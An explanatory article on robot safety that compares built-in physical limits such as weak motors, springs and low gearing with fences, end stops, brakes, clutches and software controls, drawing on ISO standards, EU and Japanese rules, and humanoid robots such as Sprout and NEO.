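# Physical limits as safety constraints for robots, compared with software controls

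## What limits a robot's body and what limits its behaviour

To keep robots from injuring people, designers can make the robot's body too light or too weak to do much damage, add fences, brakes and stops around it, or leave the machine strong and use software to limit what it does. Most robots combine these methods, and choosing the right combination has become harder since AI models began generating movements that engineers used to specify in advance.

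Suppose a robot arm on a workbench is reaching towards a person to hand over a cup of coffee. Several things could prevent an injury. The motors may be too weak to hurt anyone, or a spring in the elbow may give way on contact. A steel end stop may block the joint before the gripper reaches the person. A fence may stand between them, or a brake may grip the joint if the power fails. A safety-rated controller may cut the motor power once the arm passes a set speed. A safety filter, which is a program that checks each motion command and changes it as little as needed to stay within set bounds, may divert the path away from the person's face. The AI model that plans the movement may also refuse the instruction.

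We can sort all of these limits by what would have to change for them to stop working. That may be a part, a wire, a setting, a program or a prompt, meaning the words or images that someone gives the AI model.

| What holds the arm back | Kind of limit | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | Physical limit | A part: someone fits a stronger motor or another gearbox |
| Spring in the joint | Physical limit | A part: the spring breaks, or someone swaps in a rigid link |
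| End stop | Restraint | A part: the stop shears off, or someone unbolts it |
| Fence | Restraint | A part, or a wire where the fence has a gate with a switch |
| Brake | Restraint | A part, such as a worn lining, or a wire that feeds the release coil |
| Safety-rated controller | Safety-rated control | A setting, or a wire that bridges a sensor input |
| Safety filter | Software limit | A program: a bug, an update, a wrong estimate of where the person is |
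| The AI model's refusal | Software limit | A prompt |

A physical limit comes from the robot's body (its mass, motor power, strength, reach or energy supply) and holds whatever the software commands. A restraint is a physical device added to the robot or its surroundings to confine or stop it. A software limit holds only while a program enforces it. Safety-rated control is a little harder to classify because it often runs on software, but engineers usually duplicate and test it, and they assess its probability of dangerous failure against a standard.

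Product descriptions can blur the line between physical limits and software controls. A motor described as "weak" may be a strong motor whose drive caps the current. Compliance, meaning how easily a joint gives way under force, may come from a real spring or from a control program that imitates one. End stops also have a software equivalent. *Collaborative Robots*, a guide from the robot maker Omron, defines safety-rated space limiting as a limit on the range of motion imposed by software or firmware with sufficient safety-rated performance. A mechanical stop and a software limit can stop the arm at the same place, but different faults would cause them to fail.

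The test shows what kind of access a change requires. Someone has to be at the machine to change a part, but may need only a network connection to change a program. The test does not rank limits by strength. A fence panel may come off in a minute, which is why the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) requires makers to fix such panels so that they open only with tools. A speed setting behind a good password may be harder to change than the panel.

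A physical limit also covers both accidents and sabotage. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots run by AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that engineers have traditionally kept safety (random faults) apart from security (deliberate attacks). The two tend to converge in robots. An attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same false reading in a distance sensor, and the arm then makes the same wrong movement.

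### Mass, speed and gears

How badly the arm can hurt someone depends first on its kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it.

The mass in that formula is the effective mass, the mass that a person struck by a moving part feels. It is usually less than the mass of the whole robot given on its data sheet. An arm that swings about one joint at angular speed ω has energy ½Iω², where I is its moment of inertia about the joint (its resistance to being spun up). A point at distance r from the joint moves at v = ωr, so the energy equals ½(I/r²)v², and a person hit at that point feels a mass of I/r². With several joints, the effective mass also depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. A straightened arm feels much heavier end-on than from the side.

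Part of I comes from the motor. Electric motors work best at high speed and low torque (turning force), so most robot joints have a gearbox. With a gear ratio of N to 1, the motor turns N times for every turn of the joint. The motor's rotor, with inertia J, then has kinetic energy ½J(Nω)², which equals ½(N²J)ω². The rotor therefore adds N²J to the inertia at the joint. This is called the reflected inertia, and it grows with the square of the gear ratio.

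A motor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gear has a reflected inertia of 100² × 0.0001 = 1 kg m². A person touching the end of a 0.5 m arm feels this as a mass of 1 / 0.5² = 4 kg. With a 10:1 gear, the same motor's reflected inertia is 0.01 kg m², and the person feels 0.04 kg. At 1 m/s, the motor contributes 2 joules to the impact energy with the 100:1 gear and 0.02 joules with the 10:1 gear.

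If the arm's link is a uniform 2 kg rod, it adds another 0.67 kg of effective mass at the tip, bringing the totals to about 4.7 kg and 0.7 kg. Changing the gear cuts the motor's share by a factor of 100 but the total by a factor of less than seven. Once the motor's share is this small, only a lighter arm can reduce the total much further.

The lower gear ratio also makes the arm weaker. A gearbox multiplies torque by the gear ratio N, so a motor that produces 0.2 N m gives 20 N m at the joint through the 100:1 gear (ignoring friction) and only 2 N m through the 10:1 gear. Holding the 2 kg rod level takes nearly 5 N m, so the arm with the 10:1 gear would need a bigger motor or a counterweight to lift itself, let alone the coffee.

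A spring between the gearbox and the link partly shields a person from the motor's inertia in a collision. The spring barely twists during a blow of a few milliseconds, so the person feels mostly the link and very little of the motor.

### Blows, clamping and safe states

Transient contact is a brief blow after which the struck body part can move away. Clamping traps a body part between the robot and something solid, so the force can persist. Precise, another robot maker, tells designers in a hardware manual to consider clamping in low-speed collisions as well, and to add the person's speed and inertia to the robot's in some free-space impacts.

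The harm from a blow depends mostly on the arm's effective mass and speed. When an arm clamps a person, it may barely be moving, and the sustained force equals the joint torque divided by the distance from the joint. With the 100:1 gear above, a torque of 20 N m at 0.5 m produces a steady 40 N at the tip at any approach speed, so a speed limit alone does not reduce this force.

A safe state is the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong, traditionally with motion stopped and power removed. This is nearly always right for a saw. It works for a robot arm holding coffee only if a brake takes over when the motors lose power, and the European Union's rules for control systems require that a machine not drop a piece it is holding. Stopping can also make matters worse, because a braked arm that has clamped someone's hand keeps it trapped, and a two-legged robot falls over without power.

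### A fixed program and a model that chooses

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations. From the 1950s to the 1970s, robots replayed fixed motions with no sensory feedback. From the 1970s to the 2000s, they followed if-then rules to react to input from cameras and from force and touch sensors. Since the 2010s, robots have used AI to plan, learn and generalise beyond their original programming.

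The two kinds of robot differ in what an engineer can check for safety beforehand. If the coffee arm replays a recorded path, somebody can run that path a hundred times with the chair empty, measure where the gripper goes and position the end stop to match. A robot foundation model, a large AI model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements, produces a path that may never have occurred before. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) describe humanoid robots with such models as systems that interpret goals and adapt their behaviour to different situations and users' preferences. This adaptability is the reason for buying such a robot, but it also means that nobody can list all its movements in advance.

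Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a hazardous action, because screening the text does not verify that the motion suits the robot's joints, its hardware or the room. For example, a robot asked to "pass me the coffee" could injure someone, depending on how hot the coffee is and where the person's head is.

For machines with what it calls self-evolving behaviour, the European Union requires that the control system not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, but leaves movements within that space open. The control system must also block changes to settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation.

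### Functional, physical and behavioural safety

Feng and colleagues distinguish three concerns that engineers took up one after another. Functional safety deals with component failures, such as a broken position sensor in the elbow that lets the arm swing past the cup. Its methods are hazard analysis, redundancy and graded reliability targets for each safety function. Physical safety became a concern when robots began to share workspaces with people. It deals with harmful contact, including by robots that are working perfectly. Its central document is ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. Behavioural safety deals with the decisions a robot makes when it perceives only part of its surroundings. Even if every component works, the arm may pour the coffee over the keyboard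 or the person.

Yang and colleagues describe a behavioural failure in which a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull the car over when it should have kept it stopped. No part was broken, and pulling over is usually the cautious thing to do.

Feng and colleagues use "physical safety" to cover more than physical limits. The core methods they list for it include force limits and impedance control, a technique that makes a motor behave like a spring, and software alone may enforce either. A robot can therefore meet the aims of physical safety without any physical limits in its body. Knowing whether a physical part or a program enforces a safeguard is more useful for judging how it might fail than knowing which safety concern it addresses.

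The survey treats the three concerns as cumulative, so a robot with excellent judgement still needs interlocks and compliant contact. Feng and colleagues also call the physical layer of sensors, actuators and power supply the last line of defence against physical harm. They argue this from the architecture and offer no measurement, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because every error higher up has to pass through the motors before it can hurt anyone. A motor that cannot deliver 40 N will not do so even if a sensor breaks, an update is hacked or a plan is foolish, though it also cannot do so when the job requires that force.

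*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most deal with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Which measure comes first

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, sets out a long-standing order of preference in three steps. The designer first removes or reduces hazards through the design of the machine itself, then adds guards and other protective devices for the hazards that remain. Warnings and instructions for the user come last.

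In the 2003 version of its standard, ISO explained that it puts design first because measures built into the machine's own characteristics are "likely to remain effective", whereas experience had shown that even well-designed safeguarding "may fail or be violated". IDEC, a maker of safety components, adds in its summary of the standard that design is the only step that can eliminate a hazard altogether. Its examples include reducing the driving energy, which for a robot means a weaker motor, and automating the feeding of a machine so that people have less reason to go near it. Automated feeding leaves the machine as strong as before, so safe design in ISO's sense covers more than a weak body. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the three-step method.

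European Union law requires the same order. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) obliges manufacturers to apply three principles "in the order given". They must first eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks through inherently safe design and construction. They must then take protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally inform users of any risks that those measures do not remove. The Regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

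The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Article 54 originally gave the date as 14 January 2027, but a correction changed it, as a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. A 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly also gives the later date. There is no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

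The order does not impose a legal duty to build weak robots. The same annex requires machinery to be fit for its function, and the words "if that is not possible" give makers considerable latitude. The maker of an arm that lifts engine blocks can argue that its function requires strength, and then rely on fences and safety-rated control, but that argument is harder to make for an arm that hands over coffee.

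Of the eight limits on that arm, the weak motor and the spring belong to the first step. The end stop, the fence, the brake and the safety-rated controller belong to the second. A safety filter can also belong to the second step, since the Regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" among safety components. The AI model's refusal does not clearly belong to any step. According to Gowling WLG, if a maker relies on machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must always certify it. A weak motor does not trigger this requirement.

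Whether a refusal counts as a safety function may depend on what the maker says it is for. Under the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough. However, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that systems whose failure could endanger health and safety also count as safety components, which would seem to include a model that controls a strong robot arm. The European Commission has yet to add the AI Act's relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those additions will apply only from 2 August 2028, about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

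## The case for building the robot too weak to injure people

Supporters of weak robots argue that a robot without the energy or strength to injure anyone is safe even when its software fails, because the worst it can do is bump into someone.

The argument is especially attractive for robots that run on foundation models, because nobody can list their movements in advance. To show that a software limit works, an engineer has to show that it catches every dangerous command the model might give. If the robot's body is weak, the engineer can ignore the commands and instead measure the robot's weight, its top speed and the greatest force at its hand, which together give a bound that covers any movement. Someone who distrusts the maker can repeat the measurements without seeing the code.

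Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this argument in August 2021, when he announced the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot code-named Optimus. He said Tesla was designing it, at a mechanical level, so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it" (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work*). It would stand 1.73 m tall, weigh 57 kg and reach 5 mph (2.2 m/s). It would be able to carry 45 lb (20 kg) and deadlift 150 lb (68 kg), according to DroneDJ's *Why is Elon Musk, posterchild of AI doomsday, creating AI-powered robots?*

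These were targets for a machine that did not exist yet. The figure dancing on stage was an actor in a suit, and Musk warned that the robot "probably won't work" at first (Morris, 2021, *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*).

At full walking speed, the Tesla Bot's kinetic energy would be ½ × 57 × 2.235², or about 142 J, the same as that of a 57 kg person jogging at that speed. Two joggers who collide usually avoid serious injury, but a jogger can knock a frail person to the ground, and the robot's shell is harder than a human body. A fall would release more energy, up to 57 × 9.81 × 0.865, or about 480 J, if the robot's centre of mass is at half its height. Limiting the robot's walking speed would not reduce that energy.

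Being able to outrun or overpower a robot helps a healthy adult who sees it coming and has somewhere to go, but it does little for a toddler, a patient in bed or anyone the robot hits from behind. In an accident, the force and energy of the contact matter more than whether the person could outrun the robot. Regulators who wanted to treat weaker robots more leniently have mostly written their rules in terms of power, force, mass and energy.

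### Weakness as a legal threshold

Japan has exempted weak machines from its safeguarding rule for industrial robots since 1983. Article 150-4 of its workplace safety ordinance requires employers to put up a fence or enclosure, or take other necessary measures, wherever contact with a running industrial robot could endanger workers. According to *産業用ロボット関連法規(抜粋)* (2018), the Japan Robot Association's digest of robot law, a government notification excludes a machine from the legal definition of an industrial robot if its drive motor has a rated output of 80 W or less. If the machine has several motors, only the largest one counts.

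Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80 W motor (ignoring friction) can push with 80 N at 1 m/s or 800 N at 0.1 m/s. The rule therefore limits how quickly a joint can deliver energy, but a joint with enough gearing can still squeeze very hard if it moves slowly. Energy also builds up over time, so an 80 W motor can put 40 J into an arm during a half-second swing. The rating describes the power a motor can sustain, and many motors can exceed it for a few seconds before they overheat.

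Because the limit applied only to a robot's largest motor, manufacturers could build quite elaborate robots under it. In 2009 the Japanese manufacturer Kawada Robotics announced Nextage, a two-armed humanoid torso on a pedestal, designed to coexist with people. A catalogue from THK (2023), a maker of machine components, lists a version with 15 powered axes (six in each arm, two in the neck and one in the waist), none above 80 W, so the motors could total as much as 1,200 W and still comply. The robot weighs 36 kg without its pedestal, and each arm has a rated payload of 2.5 kg.

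Kawada Robotics advertises that Nextage can work without a fence because of its low-power motors, but adds the condition "with risk assessment". It also fits brakes that stop the arms from dropping when the power fails, and sells a certified function that monitors whether the robot is standing still while people are near. Kawada evidently thinks the 80 W limit helps but leaves other hazards to deal with.

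The law long left it unclear whether people could work beside stronger robots without a fence. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) settled the question with a notice on 24 December 2013, explained in its leaflet *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました。* (2013). An employer may now do without the fence if a documented risk assessment finds that contact would not endanger workers, or if the robot's designers, makers and installers have certified it under the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots.

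The risk assessment has to cover the arm's force and kinetic energy, whether it could trap someone against a nearby structure, and its shape, for instance a protruding part at eye level. An assessor cannot judge the last two hazards from the arm's wattage.

In a letter to regional labour offices, MHLW's *産業用ロボットに係る労働安全衛生規則第150条の４の施行通達の一部改正に当たっての留意事項について* (2013), the ministry's safety division also gave examples of what would count as safe. An employer may treat a robot's force and energy as harmless if the robot's structure, rather than its control system, guarantees that they stay below the limits ISO was then drafting. To guard against trapping, the employer may either leave a gap of at least 500 mm between the arm and its surroundings or use an arm that people can push away by hand with the drive power off. These examples are closer to the weak-robot argument than the 80 W rule is, because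 they concern the force on the person and explicitly exclude control.

The 80 W exemption continued unchanged. In a later set of slides, MHLW describes it as equivalent to a condition of inherent safety.

The first edition of the international standard ISO 10218-1, published in June 2006, took a similar approach. It allowed a robot to work alongside people if its tool moved at no more than 0.25 m/s, its power stayed within 80 W, or its static force stayed within 150 N. The force limit is stricter than the power limit at speeds below about 0.53 m/s (80 W divided by 150 N), and the power limit is stricter above that.

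Researchers who studied collisions objected that the limits did not seem to be based on data about what human bodies can tolerate. The same limits applied whether a robot hit the shoulder or the eye, and whether its arm was padded or sharp, so they were too strict for some robots and too lax for others. The 2011 edition replaced them with a risk assessment for each application. It also allowed designers to limit force through either the robot's construction or safety-rated control, so a strong arm could now qualify if its controller was reliable enough.

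The latest edition, ISO 10218-1:2025, gives weakness a formal role again. It sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, as IDEC explains. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 10218 (Part 1) : 2024* (2024), a draft of the Indian version, lists a new method for measuring the maximum force of robots in Class I, the less dangerous class. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), safety functions must reach performance level d in Class II, but only level b in Class I. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while level b allows up to ten. The standard is thus consistent with a modest version of the argument, that a weak robot still needs safety controls but they can be less reliable.

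At the same time, ISO became more cautious about the robot's surroundings. Since 2025, ISO 10218-2 has applied the label "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots themselves. The obvious reason is that even a gentle arm can injure someone if its gripper holds a knife. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, also warns that people who believe a collaborative robot is safe by design may neglect other precautions.

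Drone law is a clear example of how physical thresholds shape products. Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, a drone in class C0 must weigh less than 250 g including its payload and fly no faster than 19 m/s in level flight. A drone in class C1 must either weigh less than 900 g or transmit less than 80 J to a person's head if it hits at terminal velocity, the speed at which air resistance stops a falling object from accelerating. Pilots may fly C0 drones over bystanders but not over crowds.

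DJI, the largest drone maker, released the Mavic Mini in 2019 with a take-off weight of 249 g. In Japan, where the regulatory threshold was then 200 g, it sold a 199 g version with a smaller battery.

At 19 m/s, a 249 g drone has about 45 J of kinetic energy, and one that weighs just under 900 g has about 162 J. A person hit by the heavier drone would absorb less than 162 J because a drone bounces, bends and breaks on impact, but a maker who chooses the 900 g option does not have to measure the energy transferred. A mass limit is easy to enforce because an inspector can check it with a kitchen scale. The 80 J limit is more closely related to the injury, but checking it requires a laboratory.

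### How a strong joint can hit more gently

Weak or light machines meet the Japanese and European thresholds more easily. Much of the engineering research since the 1990s has been on arms that keep their strength but do less damage in a collision. How far a design succeeds depends on which quantity it reduces: the energy of the blow, its peak force, or the sustained force the arm can apply once it has trapped someone.

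| Design | Energy of a blow | Peak force | Sustained force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker motor, same gearbox | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Low gear ratio with a larger motor | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Tendon drive with the motor outside the limb | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Spring between motor and joint | Lower at first contact; the motor's share arrives late | Lower in a short blow | Unchanged |
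| Large motor at the base, small one at the joint | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Variable stiffness | Lower at first contact when set soft | Lower when set soft | Unchanged |
| Soft covering | Nearly unchanged, but the padding absorbs part of it | Lower | Unchanged, though spread over more skin |

Reflected inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio, so lowering the ratio is the most direct way to soften an impact. *Motor Physics*, a blog post by an employee of the Norwegian-American robot maker 1X, illustrates this with two spinning wheels. A single 3 kg wheel with a radius of 0.4 m has 3 J of kinetic energy when it turns at 5 radians per second. If that mass is split between two wheels and one drives the other through a 10:1 gear, the faster wheel turns at 50 radians per second and has 150 J. With a 100:1 gear it has 15,000 J, although the slow wheel looks the same from outside.

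The square law is correct, but the post's energy figures are far higher than is typical for a robot. Its fast wheel has an inertia of 0.12 kg m², which is 1,200 times that of the small motor in the coffee-arm example above. At the same joint speed, that small motor behind a 100:1 gear would have 12.5 J of kinetic energy.

The wheel example also leaves out the torque that an arm loses with a lower gear ratio. Suppose we replace the coffee arm's 100:1 gear with a 10:1 gear and put ten of the original motors on one shaft, which keeps the torque at the joint at 20 N m. The rotors' combined inertia is 0.001 kg m², which the gear multiplies by 100, so the reflected inertia is 0.1 kg m² instead of 1. The motors then add 0.4 kg to the effective mass that a person feels at the end of the 0.5 m arm, instead of 4 kg. At equal strength, the lower gear ratio therefore cuts the reflected inertia tenfold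 rather than a hundredfold, and the arm needs ten times as many motors. It can still press on a trapped hand with 40 N.

Low gearing does help a trapped person in another way. It makes a joint easier to backdrive, which means turning the motor backwards by pushing the arm. If the power is off, the person can move the arm away by hand, much as the Japanese ministry envisages in its letter.

A motor in a robot's forearm adds to the mass that hits a person in a collision. A tendon drive pulls the joint with a cable, as muscles do through tendons in the human hand, so the motor can sit in the torso or near the shoulder, where it moves less. The cable still transmits the motor's full pull, so this makes the limb lighter without weakening it.

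Engineers traditionally made the connection between a motor and its load as stiff as possible, because stiffness helps a robot position its hand precisely. In 1995 Gill Pratt and Matthew Williamson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed putting a spring there, in a design they called a series elastic actuator. The spring shields people from the motor's inertia. It also works as a force sensor, because the torque through a spring equals its stiffness multiplied by its twist. The controller can measure the twist and adjust the motor until the arm pushes with the desired force. The factory robot Baxter later used such joints.

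Only the shielding is a physical limit. The force control depends on a program that reads the spring's twist correctly and reacts to it. If the program fails, the motor can wind up the spring until the spring passes on the motor's full torque. The wound spring also stores energy, which it can release suddenly if the obstruction gives way. With a stiffness of 200 N m per radian, a torque of 20 N m twists the spring by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and stores 1 J.

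A spring makes the arm sluggish and its quick movements less precise. Michael Zinn, Oussama Khatib and colleagues at Stanford University addressed this in 2004 by dividing the work between two motors. Holding a load against gravity takes a lot of torque, but that torque changes slowly. The quick corrections that make an arm precise need much less. Their design puts a large motor at the base of the arm and connects it to the joint through an elastic transmission, while a small motor at the joint supplies the corrections. If the arm hits someone, the person feels mainly the limb and the small motor. If the arm pins someone, however, the large motor has time to apply its full torque.

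**Variable stiffness.** Antonio Bicchi and Giovanni Tonietti of the University of Pisa proposed in the same year that the arm should change its stiffness as it moves. It would be soft at high speed, when a collision would do most harm, and stiff at low speed, when it needs to be accurate. One way to build such a joint is to have two motors pull against each other through springs, like the biceps and triceps. If both pull harder, the joint stiffens without turning. This only works if the springs get stiffer as they stretch. Ordinary springs have a constant stiffness, so pulling harder on both sides would not stiffen the joint.

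Variable stiffness is partly a software limit, because a program sets how soft the joint's physical springs are at each moment. A bug or an attacker could leave the joint stiff at full speed.

**Soft coverings.** Padding reduces the force of a blow by giving the arm more distance in which to stop. The average force is the arm's kinetic energy divided by that distance. The coffee arm with the 100:1 gear has an effective mass of about 4.7 kg at the tip, so it carries about 2.35 J at 1 m/s. If it stops within 2 mm against a part of the body that cannot move away, the average force is nearly 1,200 N. With 20 mm of padding, it is about 120 N. Once the arm has squashed the padding flat, any remaining energy goes into the person as if the padding were not there.

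Zinn's and Bicchi's groups both supported their designs with calculations of the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure from car safety. HIC is the average acceleration of the head over a short interval, raised to the power of 2.5 and multiplied by the length of the interval, using the interval that gives the highest value. Acceleration has to be in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger point out in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that both 2004 papers used metres per second squared instead.

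One g is 9.81 m/s², and 9.81 to the power of 2.5 is about 300, so the mistake would make a collision look about 300 times as severe on this scale. It inflates the figures for stiff and soft arms alike, so it does not affect the comparison between designs, but it weakens the claim that ordinary arms posed a grave danger to the head. Bicchi was himself among the researchers who published corrections, in 2008.

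### Sprout and NEO

Two recent humanoids combine several of these designs. The American company Fauna Robotics introduced Sprout in January 2026 for software developers to use around people, and describes it in *Fauna Sprout* (2026). NEO is a household robot from 1X, which gives detailed specifications on its product page, *NEO*. All the figures for both robots are the makers' own. The energies in the table are calculated from those figures, again assuming that the centre of mass is at half the robot's height.

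| | Tesla Bot, 2021 targets | Sprout | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.73 m | 1.07 m | 1.68 m |
| Mass | 57 kg | 22.7 kg | 30 kg |
| Top speed | 2.2 m/s | None published | 6.2 m/s |
| Energy at top speed | 142 J | Unknown | About 575 J |
| Energy of a fall from standing | About 480 J | About 120 J | About 250 J |
| Greatest load | 68 kg | 11.2 kg per arm, for under 10 s | 70 kg |

Sprout's main safety feature is its small size. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, Sprout would have about 22 J of kinetic energy. Mass grows roughly with the cube of height, so a Sprout scaled up to the Tesla Bot's height would weigh about 96 kg and have more than four times the energy at the same speed. In a fall it would have nearly seven times the energy, because it would also fall further. Fauna's team acknowledges that a robot shorter than an adult is at a disadvantage in some places, but considers the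 reduction in kinetic energy worth it.

The robot also has soft panels, few gaps that could pinch a finger, and motors that people can backdrive. Software also makes it gentler. A program limits fingertip force to 12 N, and the arms and legs yield when pushed largely because Fauna trained their controllers in simulation to resist pushes as little as possible. Between the body and these controllers, Fauna added a monitoring system on separate processors, which can enforce limits even if the main computer fails. Fauna's engineers evidently believe that even a small robot needs these other safeguards.

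*Fauna Sprout* also lists how much each arm can hold and for how long. With the elbow bent, the theoretical maximum is 1.1 kg indefinitely, 5 kg for up to 90 seconds and 11.2 kg, or a force of about 110 N, for up to ten seconds. Small motors can deliver several times their continuous strength until they get too hot, and an arm that has trapped someone can hurt them in less than ten seconds. A safety assessment should therefore use the ten-second limit, although the indefinite limit is the one to use for judging how much work the robot can do.

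Fauna reports no collision tests. Its paper cites an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the link between small size and safety. The physics behind that link is sound, but we cannot work out from it how hard Sprout's head would hit a child's face.

1X describes NEO as light, soft and gentle, with a deformable polymer lattice around its working parts and tendon drives that make its movements safe. It weighs little more than half as much as the Tesla Bot was planned to, but according to its specifications it can lift slightly more and run almost three times as fast. Few people can keep up its speed of 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h) for more than a short sprint, so NEO would fail the first half of Musk's test.

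Low gearing and tendons reduce the energy in a moving limb, but not the energy of the whole 30 kg body when it collides with someone. NEO's body carries about 29 J at a walk and about twenty times that at a full run. Its hands can reach 8 m/s. If the effective mass of a hand is 1 kg (1X does not publish a figure), it carries 32 J at that speed. Whether a household NEO ever moves this fast depends on what its software allows, so in everyday use the gentleness that 1X advertises may depend as much on software as on the body's design.

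1X also states a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value below 250, well under the 700 to 1,000 that car-safety rules allow. The company gives no test method, impact speed or point of contact, so a buyer can't tell whether the figure describes a fast swing of the hand or a slow brush of the forearm. The criterion also covers only blows to the head, not clamping or cuts.

Independent evidence about NEO concerns its usefulness more than its safety. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO performed no tasks autonomously in a trial with a *Wall Street Journal* journalist, and that it sometimes falls over. The same report describes the robot as slow-moving, but its speed while walking and handling dishes is little evidence of what its motors could do after a fault.

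NEO's published carrying capacity and running speed have also risen over time. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* listed an earlier version at the same weight, 66 lb, but with a carrying capacity of 44 lb and a running speed of 7.5 mph (3.4 m/s). The current version carries 55 lb. At its higher running speed, it has more than three times the kinetic energy, about 575 J compared with 168 J, and people could not tell this from its weight.

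## The case for restraints and stops that work without the robot's computer

People who favour restraints can accept a strong household robot, even one that can run at 22 km/h and lift 70 kg, provided that a device outside its computer confines it or can stop it. Of the safeguards in use, these devices are the most like handcuffs, because they leave the robot's strength intact but prevent it from using that strength.

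A stop that works without the robot's computer need not be especially reliable, but it does have to fail for different reasons than the control program. Suppose the program makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous movement goes unstopped about once in a million hours. If the program also operates the stop, the fault that causes the movement may disable the stop too, and unstopped movements can become almost as frequent as once in 1,000 hours.

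### Fences, end stops and tethers

The usual restraint for an industrial robot is a fence with an interlocked gate. A switch on the gate is part of the circuit that powers the motors, so opening the gate cuts the power. The fence also has to stand far enough from the robot that a person who opens the gate can't reach the arm before it stops. A heavy arm may need half a second to stop, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m.

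A gate interlock protects only people who enter through the gate. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the fence to fix a robot arm, accidentally set it moving and was crushed. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, his colleagues did not know that opening the gate would have turned the arm off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator, who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor instead of using the interlocked entrance. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him.

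Both men went in for work reasons, and going over the barrier was quicker than going through it. Robert Williams's earlier death, at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, had a different cause. The automated inventory system had a fault, so his employer sent him into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand, and a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind. The plant had a tagging procedure for such visits, but nobody had taught it to him.

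These cases show that people bypass restraints, but not how often. Nobody counts the workers that gates have saved, and Hackaday's figure of at least 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015 does not separate deaths involving bypassed fences from other deaths.

A mechanical end stop is harder to avoid because it is a solid block in the path of the joint, but it has to absorb the arm's energy. An arm with a moment of inertia of 50 kg m² swinging at 2 radians per second has 100 J of kinetic energy. If a rubber buffer half a metre from the joint stops it within 20 mm, the average force on the buffer is 5,000 N, plus any force the motor is still adding. A block strong enough for the original arm may shear off after someone fits a faster motor. Within the range the stop allows, the arm can still move at full speed and with full force.

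Tethers limit how far a mobile robot can go, and developers also hang legged robots from overhead straps to catch them when they fall. A tether can cause problems if the control program does not allow for it. Knutsson's *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that began flailing its arms and legs when it met a physical constraint its software did not account for. Each correction led to a more aggressive one. Nobody was seriously hurt, but a strap that keeps a robot upright does not protect people within reach of its arms.

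### Brakes and clutches

In a robot joint's brake, a spring usually presses the friction surfaces together, and an electromagnet has to pull them apart before the joint can move. If the power fails, a wire breaks or someone presses the emergency stop, the magnet releases and the spring closes the brake.

This arrangement protects against loss of power, but oil or a worn lining can still let the joint slip. Many such brakes are meant to hold a stationary arm rather than stop a moving one. The *User Manual* for the Meca500, a small robot arm, tells owners not to disconnect the power while the robot is moving, because doing so can wear out the brakes early.

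The Meca500 has brakes only on its first three joints. When the power goes off, those joints lock and the wrist moves freely, which makes the robot less likely to pin or pinch someone. The manual warns that the tool may then sink slowly under its own weight and, depending on its type, injure someone. Locking the wrist would prevent this but would also trap any finger caught under the tool, so the designer has to choose between the two hazards without knowing which will arise.

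A slipping clutch limits force without stopping the robot. A spring presses two surfaces together, and above a set torque they slide past each other however hard the motor turns. The coffee arm described earlier can press with 40 N at its tip. A clutch that slips at 8 N m would still hold up the 2 kg arm and a 300 g cup, which together need about 6.4 N m, but it would cut the motor's push at the tip to 16 N. Unlike a speed limit, the clutch therefore reduces the force on a trapped hand. But rust can seize it, and oil can make it slip too early and drop the cup.

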